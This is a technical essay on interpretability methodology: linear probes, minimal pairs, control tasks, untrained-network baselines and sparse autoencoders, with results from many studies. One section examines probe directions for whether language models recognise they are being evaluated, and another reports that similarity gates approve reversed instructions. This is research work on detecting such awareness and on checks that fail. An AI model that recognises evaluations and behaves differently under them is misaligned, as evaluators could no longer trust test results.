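In *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), the position of interest failed the check. The paper studies vision-language models that generate a few "latent tokens" before answering a question about an image. These are vectors that the model feeds back into itself instead of words, and training pushes them to resemble the embedding of the relevant part of the image. The model is then meant to use them to answer.

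The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested them on 191 multiple-choice questions. They fitted linear probes for the correct letter at the vector that produces the answer and at the last latent token. For comparison, they probed the average over the question's tokens, which the model processes before it generates any latents. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

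| Version | Network | Answer vector | Last latent | Question average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.2 | 69.1 | 32.5 | 54.4 |
| Noise added to latents in training | 71.7 | 66.0 | 41.9 | 57.5 |
| Image matching dropped midway | 69.6 | 64.9 | 33.0 | 62.2 |
| Two-stage latents | 57.1 | 50.2 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| Three-stage latents | 57.1 | 48.7 | 34.6 | 43.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report chance accuracy as 25%, but always guessing the most frequent letter scores 37%, because that letter is correct for 71 of the 191 questions. At the latent token, only the version trained with noise scores above 37%, and by little more than one standard error. In the baseline, the answer vector passes the check for carrying the answer almost perfectly. The latent token fails it, although the question tokens before the latent already carry part of the answer.

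With so few questions and 2,048 numbers in each vector, a probe could easily miss a weak signal. The researchers also changed the latents and watched the output, which gives much stronger evidence. Setting all the latents to zero lowered the baseline's accuracy by 2.6 points, or five questions. Replacing them with latents from other questions raised it by 1.6 points. Across all versions and kinds of damage, accuracy never changed by more than 4.2 points. Even if a probe found an object's colour in these latents, that would reveal very little about how the model answers.

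A failed probe alone would not have justified that conclusion. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which adding certain vectors changed a model's output as intended, even though three different readouts failed to find the answer. This happened in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model.

### When the probe beats the network

Sometimes the probe does better than the network. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions from Villuri and colleagues, half of which had invalid conclusions, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on layer 18 got 89.8% right.

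Most of the difference came from the model's threshold for answering "yes". When it has to choose between "yes" and "no", it computes m = u · h, where h is the final vector and u is the output weights for "yes" minus those for "no", and answers "yes" if m is positive. Valid conclusions tended to get a higher m than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, but m was positive for every question and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81.0% on types of argument not used for the fitting, without any access to the inner layers. The 8B model had a different problem, giving neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses.

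The probe also learns from labelled examples and can use clues unrelated to the logic. A probe still had an AUC of 0.817 with the premises removed from the input, compared with 0.962 with them included, because many invalid conclusions sound implausible by themselves. When the invalid version only swapped roles within the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This larger gap is better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

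A probe that beats the network passes the task-answer check, since the answer is readable from the embedding. That the network fails to use this information is a further claim. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions a model got wrong, a probe on the final layer found the right answer 73.9% of the time, and takes this as support for the idea that information is "present but not used".

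*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final vector equal Z, and let the network's scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the final vector gets all those cases right. But the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so a probe on the scores could do equally well. The output step has lost no information about the answer, and the network errs only because it picks the answer with the higher score.

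A fairer test is to train one decoder on the final vector and another on the scores, then compare them on the same errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. On 193 errors from a late checkpoint, the final-vector decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. Their average losses differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so the experiment gave no evidence that the final vector contained information missing from the scores. With only 20 training examples per answer, it could have missed a modest difference.

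## Checking that inputs with different structure get different embeddings

A network can give identical embeddings to two inputs that differ in the property a researcher wants to probe, even when those embeddings contain the answer to the network's task. If a test set consists entirely of such pairs, and the two inputs in each pair have different labels, every probe scores exactly 50%.

More often, the embeddings differ, but the inputs also differ in words, length or topic, and the probe predicts the label from those differences. If a data set takes its past-tense sentences from novels and its present-tense sentences from cookery books, a probe that detects only whether a sentence comes from a recipe will seem to detect tense. To guard against both problems, researchers can use minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in the structure under study and as little as possible otherwise.

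### The same words in a different order

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words in different roles. Suppose the token embeddings are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "bites" and (1, 1) for "man". An encoder that adds them up produces (2, 2) for both sentences, so no probe can identify the biter from that sum. The probe might still score well on ordinary text by always predicting the dog, because dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs.

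The encoder now reads the words in order and halves its previous vector before adding each new word's vector, so h_i = 0.5 h_{i−1} + x_i, starting from (0, 0).

| Words read | dog bites man | man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | (1.25, 1.5) | (1.25, 0.75) |

The final vectors differ in their second number, and a probe that tests whether that number is above 1 classifies both sentences correctly. Nothing in this encoder comes from training, and the factor of 0.5 is arbitrary. Separation is therefore necessary for a claim about structure, but it is not evidence that the network learned that structure. This also applies to decoder-only transformers, because the injectivity theorem covers random weights as well as trained ones.

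That theorem concerns the last token. At earlier positions, a decoder-only model can give two different sentences the same vector. "The dog bit the mailman" and "The dog was bitten by the mailman" begin with the same two words, so their vectors at "dog" match each other both before and after training. A probe for the dog's role can't distinguish the sentences there, so it has to use a later position.

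### Two triangles and a hexagon

Some architectures cannot separate certain inputs at any position. Graph neural networks work on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the standard design, message passing, each node repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, writes one round as

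m_v = AGG{M(h_v, h_u) : u a neighbour of v},  new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

where M and U are learned functions and AGG is an operation, such as a sum, that ignores the order of the neighbours. After the last round, the network pools the node vectors into one embedding for the whole graph.

A hexagon and a graph made of two separate triangles both have six nodes, each with two neighbours. If every node starts with the value 1 and adds its neighbours' values to its own in each round, all the nodes in both graphs have the value 3 after one round and 9 after two, so both graphs have totals of 18 and then 54. Other choices of M, U and AGG change the numbers, but the two graphs still get the same embedding because every node always receives the same messages as every other. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) explains that, if the nodes have no distinguishing features,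 message passing cannot tell apart graphs with the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbours per node, and it cannot count a graph's connected parts.

A probe for the number of triangles might do well on a collection of real graphs because graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles. It might even do better after training, if training made the number of edges easier to read from the embeddings. This improvement over the untrained network would be real, but it could be mistaken for a gain in information about triangles. Testing the probe on the triangles and the hexagon would reveal the mistake.

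*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists several ways around the limit, including giving each node random features. The triangles and the hexagon then get different embeddings, but the hexagon's own embedding also changes when the random numbers change. The distance between the two graphs' embeddings is therefore informative only when compared with the distance between the hexagon's embeddings from two runs with different random features.

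### How far apart is far enough

The same reasoning applies to sentences. If the same ten words follow both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", each word halves the earlier difference, so the gap of 0.75 shrinks to about 0.0007. The embeddings are still different, but changing the final word from "dog" to "man" would move either one by 1. To turn the gap into a difference of one unit, a linear probe would have to multiply the second number by more than 1,300, which would magnify the effects of all the other words by the same factor.

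Sverdlov makes a similar criticism of research on graph networks, which usually asks whether two graphs get different embeddings and not how different they are. A stronger requirement is that, for some positive constants c and C,

c · ρ(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C · ρ(G, H)

where F(G) is the embedding of graph G and ρ is a measure of how much two graphs differ. The lower bound stops different graphs from crowding together, and the upper bound stops similar ones from drifting far apart. A network that Sverdlov and colleagues designed to satisfy such bounds kept an accuracy of 100% on two tasks that require carrying information across a graph, at every distance they tested up to 15. Standard networks gradually failed as the distance grew.

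Researchers seldom have such guarantees for a language model, but they can divide the average distance between embeddings within minimal pairs by the average distance between rewordings that keep the same structure, such as "The dog bit the mailman" and "The dog bit the postman". A ratio far below 1 means that such rewording moves the embedding much more than changing the structure does.

This comparison is fair only if both kinds of edit change a similar amount of text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Inserting "very well" into a long sentence about research grants produced an embedding with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence produced one with a similarity of 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the embedding less.

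Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that this pattern depends on how people write the examples. Frias studied software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same, and compared reversed instructions with faithful restatements in nine encoder configurations. Restating an instruction moved the embedding further than reversing it in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But a reversal typically changes one word, while a restatement replaces nearly all of them. An original and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined distinct tokens, compared with about 6% for an original and its restatement. When Frias held this overlap constant, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The corpus had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, but it is enough to show that a comparison that doesn't match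 token overlap can give the opposite answer.

Even a fair measure of the distance between embeddings does not determine what a probe can read from them. For example, embeddings might consist of 1,000 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, with the labelled property shifting one of those numbers by 3. The embeddings of two unrelated inputs would then typically be 44.7 apart if the inputs had the same label and 44.8 apart if they had different labels. Despite this small difference, a linear probe that uses the shifted number would predict the label correctly 93% of the time.

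Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, report a related mismatch in real models. They represented each sentence in two ways, by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of a special token for the whole sentence. In Electra, these two embeddings are almost at right angles, but probes on them reached similar average scores for word forms, syntax and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two embeddings are close together, but the probes' scores differed much more. A low distance ratio is therefore a reason to look further. The next step would be to measure how far new minimal pairs move along the probe's own direction, compared with rewordings.

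### Building the pairs

Researchers can often start from published lists of sentence pairs. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes a list with reversals, such as "The dog bit the mailman" and "The mailman bit the dog", and changes of attachment, such as "The old man's hat was red" and "The man's old hat was red". Some reversals also change how plausible the sentence is, as when lions hunting zebras becomes zebras hunting lions. A probe trained to separate the original sentences from the reversed ones could rely on that difference in plausibility. Pairs such as "The writer inspired the reader" and "The reader inspired the writer" are better because both sentences are plausible.

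*Sentence Smith* (2025) automates the process by parsing a sentence into a representation of its meaning, swapping the roles and generating a new sentence. It turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake", which researchers can compare with a true paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent." The role swap shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does, so using these three sentences alone would repeat the problem Frias identified. Frias's design has four variants of each original, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and high or low word overlap.

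The researcher also needs a measure of how minimal a pair is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) uses the cosine distance between the two sentences' embeddings. Using this measure would be circular if the embeddings came from the network under study, because the researcher would be selecting pairs by the quantity the check is meant to measure. Frias matched the pairs by word overlap before running any encoder.

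Both members of a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Suppose "The dog bit the mailman" is in the training set and the reversed sentence is in the test set. If the probe has only memorised that "mailman" goes with a certain label, it will get the second sentence wrong, and over many such pairs it will score below chance.

The test should also use words and sentence patterns absent from the training set. In active sentences the biter always comes first, so a probe can learn "first noun" instead of "biter". Testing it on "The mailman was bitten by the dog" shows which one it learned. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar bias in probes for grammatical links between words. Most links in the probes' training data join adjacent words, and the paper proposes a benchmark of controlled sentences.

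### Probing syntax with nonsense words

A more drastic way to hold out words is to test the probe on invented ones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They made these by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of a parsed corpus with invented words of the same grammatical form. The parse trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

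The probes used embeddings from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, to predict how words connect in the parse tree. With one kind of probe, the share of correctly identified links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word and its position.

The other kind, the structural probe, predicts how many steps apart two words are in the tree. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with two baselines that ignore the words and so score the same on both versions. The first predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580 and fell behind even the second baseline, which links each word to the next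 and scores 0.584.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that these models lack syntax. The probes had learned from ordinary sentences and may have relied on meaning because it was available. Training them on nonsense sentences as well would have been a better test, but there were too few invented words for that. The invented words were also unfamiliar to the language models, which could have disturbed how the models processed the whole sentence. Still, the result shows that less of the probes' success was due to syntax than the original scores suggested. Training may not account for all of the remaining lead either, because random layers also mix information from neighbouring words, and the experiment had no untrained network to compare against.

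### What the text alone gives away

Comparing a probe with a classifier trained only on surface features shows how much of the probe's score could come from the network's computation. If the two inputs in each pair contain the same words but have opposite labels, a classifier based on word counts scores exactly 50%. A classifier based on adjacent words can still learn that "dog bites" goes with one label and "bites dog" with the other, so the baseline should include such features. It should also be tested on the same held-out words as the probe.

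*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) presents a demanding baseline for probes that try to detect whether a language model saw a text in training. The baseline combines the average of the token embeddings, short sequences of characters, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and measures of how predictable the text is to an unrelated language model. On WikiMIA, a widely used test set for this purpose, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of about 0.855. WikiMIA's "seen" and "unseen" texts come from different periods and differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe can score well without detecting any memory of the text. The baseline scored between 0.508 and 0.515 when the two sets came from a random split of a single pool.

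Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can overstate the network's contribution when the baseline is weak. Braun tested this method in simulations in which the network contributed nothing. The method wrongly indicated a contribution in 3% of runs when the baseline had 96 surface features and in 99% when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was less accurate (0.570 instead of 0.652) because the same number of examples had to determine many more weights. Researchers should therefore choose a baseline by its accuracy on held-out data, not by its number of features.

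Braun's alternative is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If the layers' weights w_ℓ add up to zero, the baseline's accuracy B cancels:

Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B) = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ

where A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. But surface features can themselves be easier to read at some layers than at others, and correcting for that introduced a lot of noise. The only result in a usable comparison that had seemed significant, with p = 0.0075, rose to p = 0.0745 once Braun took this noise into account.

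Even a crude baseline can be informative if the test data are new. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven embedding models for the proficiency of language learners, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. The baseline used only an essay's length, average sentence length and average word length. They scored both the probes and the baseline by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large errors more heavily than small ones.

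| Test essays | Average probe | Surface baseline | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The mix of levels in each collection partly explains the drop. In the Italian one, 775 of 806 essays are at one of two neighbouring levels, and the collection of English essays by French speakers has only one essay below the intermediate levels. A probe that recognises the collection can therefore guess the level well. The embeddings may still contain some general information about proficiency, since the best linear probe reached 0.520 on new collections, although only at the layer where it scored highest. A new collection also often has a new language and a different mix of levels, which makes the test harder for the baseline too.

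### When the probe follows the prompt

The wording of a prompt can also be a surface feature. Several groups have looked for a direction in a language model's embeddings that separates evaluations from ordinary use. They subtracted the average embedding of ordinary prompts from the average embedding of prompts that announce a test. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of framing and placed them around identical task texts, which gave 36 directions per model.

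Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed better or worse at telling evaluations from ordinary use. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording.

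Splitting the tasks into halves would not have revealed the problem because both halves share the same framing, so the researcher has to hold out whole framings. The standard test set for this work has a separate flaw. Its evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its ordinary prompts are real user requests. A baseline classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for one that used only their length. High scores on this set are therefore weak evidence that a model represents evaluation itself. The model might still do so, and the part of the direction that all the wordings share would be a reasonable place to look.

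### Grammaticality and the missing untrained network

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these precautions in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on ordinary sentences and on damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They tested the probes on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The errors in BLiMP are much subtler than the damage in the training sentences, so the probes could not succeed by recognising familiar examples.

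With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in between 84% and 85% of pairs. Average log-probability per token, which measures how likely a sentence is under the model, did so in 78%. With OLMo-3-7B, the probe did so in 80% of pairs and log-probability in 79%. But log-probability did better than the probe in all six models on errors in ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated word or phrase, and in the agreement of words like "themselves".

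The researchers also used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did worse than log-probability on these pairs, which suggests that it was not simply measuring how likely a sentence is. This result doesn't show how well simple counts of neighbouring words would do on the same pairs, which matters because many grammatical errors also create rare word combinations.

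Wang, Qiu and colleagues describe grammaticality as something the models acquire, but they probed only fully trained versions. To support that claim, they would need to run the same pairs through untrained networks and fit new probes there. For example, if the recurrent encoder starts with a factor of 0.5, ten extra words reduce the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" to about 0.0007. If training raised the factor to 0.9, the difference after the same ten words would be 0.066, about 90 times larger, while changing the last word would still move the vector by 1. The encoder gives the two sentences different embeddings with either factor, but word order would be much easier to read after training.

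## Choosing an untrained network to compare with

Most probing studies report some kind of control, but the most common ones would give the same result for a trained network and an untrained one. *What are They Thinking?* uses two such controls on probes that detect concepts such as ambition in short passages. The researchers retrained the probes once with random tokens in place of the passages and once with random labels. Accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50% at every layer of all the language models they tried, and they concluded that the probes had not learned the concepts by themselves.

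An untrained network would have passed both tests. No probe can predict random labels on new passages better than chance, as in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, and random tokens have no connection with the real labels, whatever network processes them. Neither test separates what the network learned from what is already in the text. In the same study, a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy from the average of the token embeddings before any layer had processed them, compared with 92% from the last token's embedding at the final layer of Llama-3-8B.

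A comparison with random directions can rule out the possibility that any direction would have worked. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates evaluations from ordinary conversations. They used the same subtraction of averages that Noël tested, with 16 pairs of prompts. The AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models, and they report that a random direction did not separate the prompts in this way. The same control weakened another result, the correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and how much the model's reply mentioned being tested. This correlation peaked at 0.188, but random directions reached 0.134 in the same model and did better than the fitted direction in four of the six models.

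A direction fitted to an untrained network could also beat random directions, because evaluation prompts and ordinary prompts contain different words. Heidari and colleagues compared several training stages of the OLMo 3 models, but the earliest was the base model, which had already finished pretraining. Only an untrained network, given the real inputs and labels, shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the input.

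### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, attached random labels to words instead of to single examples. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary, roughly as often as the real tags occur, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might count as a preposition in all the training and test sentences. To learn this control task, a probe has to recognise each word from its embedding and memorise its tag. They then defined

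selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

The main test case was ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. It was a tenth of a point more accurate on real tags but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

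Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network with randomly weighted recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives the linear probe's results in per cent, with the control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

| Embeddings | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
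| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the embedding encodes the property. It may do so here, but a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained layers shows that the encoding need not come from training. A reader who saw only the first ELMo row could not know that random layers give almost the same accuracy.

The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than the untrained network's, and 10.5 of those points come from its lower score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang infer that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that still tags well there must be using something the network learned. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained LSTMs make neighbouring words easier to recover. Accuracy alone shows the difference for a harder property, which other word in the sentence each word depends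 on. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 79.9% on the untrained layers and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

The same linear probe memorised 75.7% of the control tags from one set of embeddings and 65.2% from another, so the control score depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that uses no separate classifier, but learns a prompt that makes the language model itself output the tag. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that one can't assume success on random labels is due only to the probe.

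*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the design of the control task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its control tag never changes. The best possible model for the task therefore memorises a tag for each word and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words, which is quite unlike tagging real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to avoid the need for control tasks by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the embeddings. Anything the probe memorises adds to that number. The paper reports that this method works without tuning the probe for selectivity, even with a kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

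Control tasks can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when the researchers patch it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore distinguish states at the same position, though probes trained on an untrained network might conceivably do so too.

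### Which weights to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing claims about neural networks against systems known to lack the mechanism in question, and lists several ways to build them. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. "Untrained" can mean several things, and four kinds of comparison network matter most for probing.

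| Comparison network | What it keeps from training | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved step-0 weights | Nothing | What did this training run add to its own starting point? |
| Fresh weights with the trained mean and variance | The scale of each weight table | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their size? |
| Random layers under trained token embeddings | The lookup table | What did the trained layers add to the token embeddings? |
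| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to then | When did the property become readable? |

The saved step-0 weights are the natural choice for a claim about a particular training run, and the developers of Pythia and OLMo 3 have published theirs. But step 0 is a single random draw, and another draw can score differently. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average. The largest difference was 0.115, between scores of about 0.86 and 0.74 for one network on one data set. Many effects of pretraining were no larger than that. On sleep staging, the random network equalled or beat the pretrained one for three of six models, and the same was true for emotion recognition. On detecting the brain's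 response to an event, five of the six pretrained models beat their random versions, by 0.032 to 0.065.

In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, by contrast, a second random draw of the weights changed the scores by about a point. Researchers can't know in advance which situation applies, so using several fresh draws as well as step 0 is safer. With enough draws, they can also test whether the trained network's score falls outside the range that random weights produce. Zhang and Bowman's other finding doesn't always carry over either, since cutting the probe's training data to 10% in the EEG study did not generally make pretrained networks look better against random ones.

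Step 0 also differs from the trained network in the size of its weights. Suppose a layer adds Wh to the vector h it receives, without the normalisation that real transformers apply. If h has d numbers and the entries of W are random with standard deviation s, then Wh is about s√d times as long as h. With d = 4,096 and s = 0.005, the added vector is about a third as long as h. If training does nothing but triple s, the added vector becomes about as long as h. The step-0 network's late embeddings then resemble its token embeddings much more closely than the trained network's do, and this alone may make a probe do better or worse.

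Redrawing each weight matrix at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained one, removes this difference. The resulting network isn't strictly untrained, because training determined the scale of its weights. If a probe scores as well on this network as on the trained one, it didn't need the learned arrangement of the weights, but the learned scale may have helped.

Conneau and colleagues, and Hewitt and Liang, kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything above them. This baseline suits claims about what a network computes from context, but it is wrong for claims about the whole network, because much of what a language model learns about words is in its token embeddings. Using it together with a fully random network roughly divides the gain from training between the token embeddings and the layers above them. If a probe scores 60% on the fully random network, 78%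 with the trained token embeddings restored and 84% on the trained network, the token embeddings account for roughly 18 of the 24 points gained. The division is rough because random layers may hide some of the information in the embeddings.

A partly trained checkpoint shows when a property became readable, and whether this happened before or after the network learned its task. It can't replace an untrained network, because a lot can change early in training. For example, some probes already score close to 100% on the OLMo 3 32B checkpoint taken after 8.4 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the way through the first stage of pretraining.

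*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests replacing the weights of a single block of layers, which tests whether a result depends on that block, and rotating the embeddings by a random orthogonal matrix Q. The rotation doesn't test a linear probe, because it leaves the predictions unchanged. A probe w on an embedding h becomes Qw on the rotated embedding Qh, and (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. The rotation does affect methods that read each dimension separately.

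### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most thorough comparison of different random networks comes from research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, called a latent, is active on only a small share of the input, and researchers hope it stands for a single recognisable concept.

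Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the layers of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did this for the trained model, the step-0 weights, and two networks with fresh weights that matched the trained mean and variance, one with random token embeddings and one with the trained embeddings. As a noise control, they used the trained model but replaced its token embeddings with fresh random numbers at every occurrence, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

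Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 latents for each autoencoder. For each latent, a large language model writes a description based on texts in which the latent is active. Given texts with certain tokens marked, the model then uses the description to predict whether those tokens activate the latent. The interpretability score is the AUC of these predictions.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks scored relatively low in the smallest model, but their gap from the trained network narrowed as model size increased. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the embeddings showed a similar pattern. Compared only with the noise control, the trained network would have seemed clearly successful. Random networks keep the regular link between a word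 and its vector, which the noise control destroys.

The two networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. The difference was clearest in the total activation of the latents in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because weights at initialisation differ greatly in size from trained ones. If so, comparing the trained model with step 0 alone would have made differences that come from the scale of the weights look like effects of training.

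They did find one measure that separated the networks. For each latent, they took the texts that activate it most and worked out what share p_i of its total activation fell on each distinct token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

in bits. A latent that responds only to the word "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents respond to meanings that many words can express. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents tended to respond to one token or a few. A latent for a single token is easy to describe, which explains how it can get a good interpretability score.

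However, high entropy alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything. The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents had no consistent tokens to respond to. Only the trained model combined good interpretability scores with rising entropy.

Why random networks give such tidy latents is less certain. If a token embedding is already a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by random weights W gives (WD)z, which is also a sum of a few directions, but different ones. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a random nonlinear network can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. They point out that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, even if the average score doesn't show it. Two earlier comparisons they cite,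 on one-layer transformers and on networks trained on board games, found a clear advantage for the trained network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values and kept the language model trained. The interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and accuracy at detecting known concepts with single latents was 0.69, compared with 0.72. This comparison tests what the autoencoder learned, much as a control task tests the probe. It doesn't measure how much the language model's own training contributes, so it complements randomising the language model.

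### A feature search that random networks mostly failed

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, obtained a very different result with a method that looks only at whether each number in an embedding is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they chose 50 example words and ran each through the model separately. If p⁺ is the share of the example words for which a dimension is positive, and p⁻ the same share for the rest of the vocabulary, the dimension's score is

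½ (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|)

A dimension that is positive for 90% of the animal words and 40% of the others scores 0.75, the threshold for counting a concept as found. The search for 175 concepts was repeated on networks with random weights.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Concepts found in random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
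| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

In the trained models, the search found nearly all the concepts. The best dimension always does fairly well by luck, because there are thousands to choose from. For sets of 50 words drawn at random, the 95th-percentile score was 0.646 in trained Qwen and 0.631 in trained Gemma. Real concepts scored lower than this in the random versions of those two models. A search without predefined concepts, starting from 200 words, found no groups in random Qwen or Gemma and one in random Mistral, which included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

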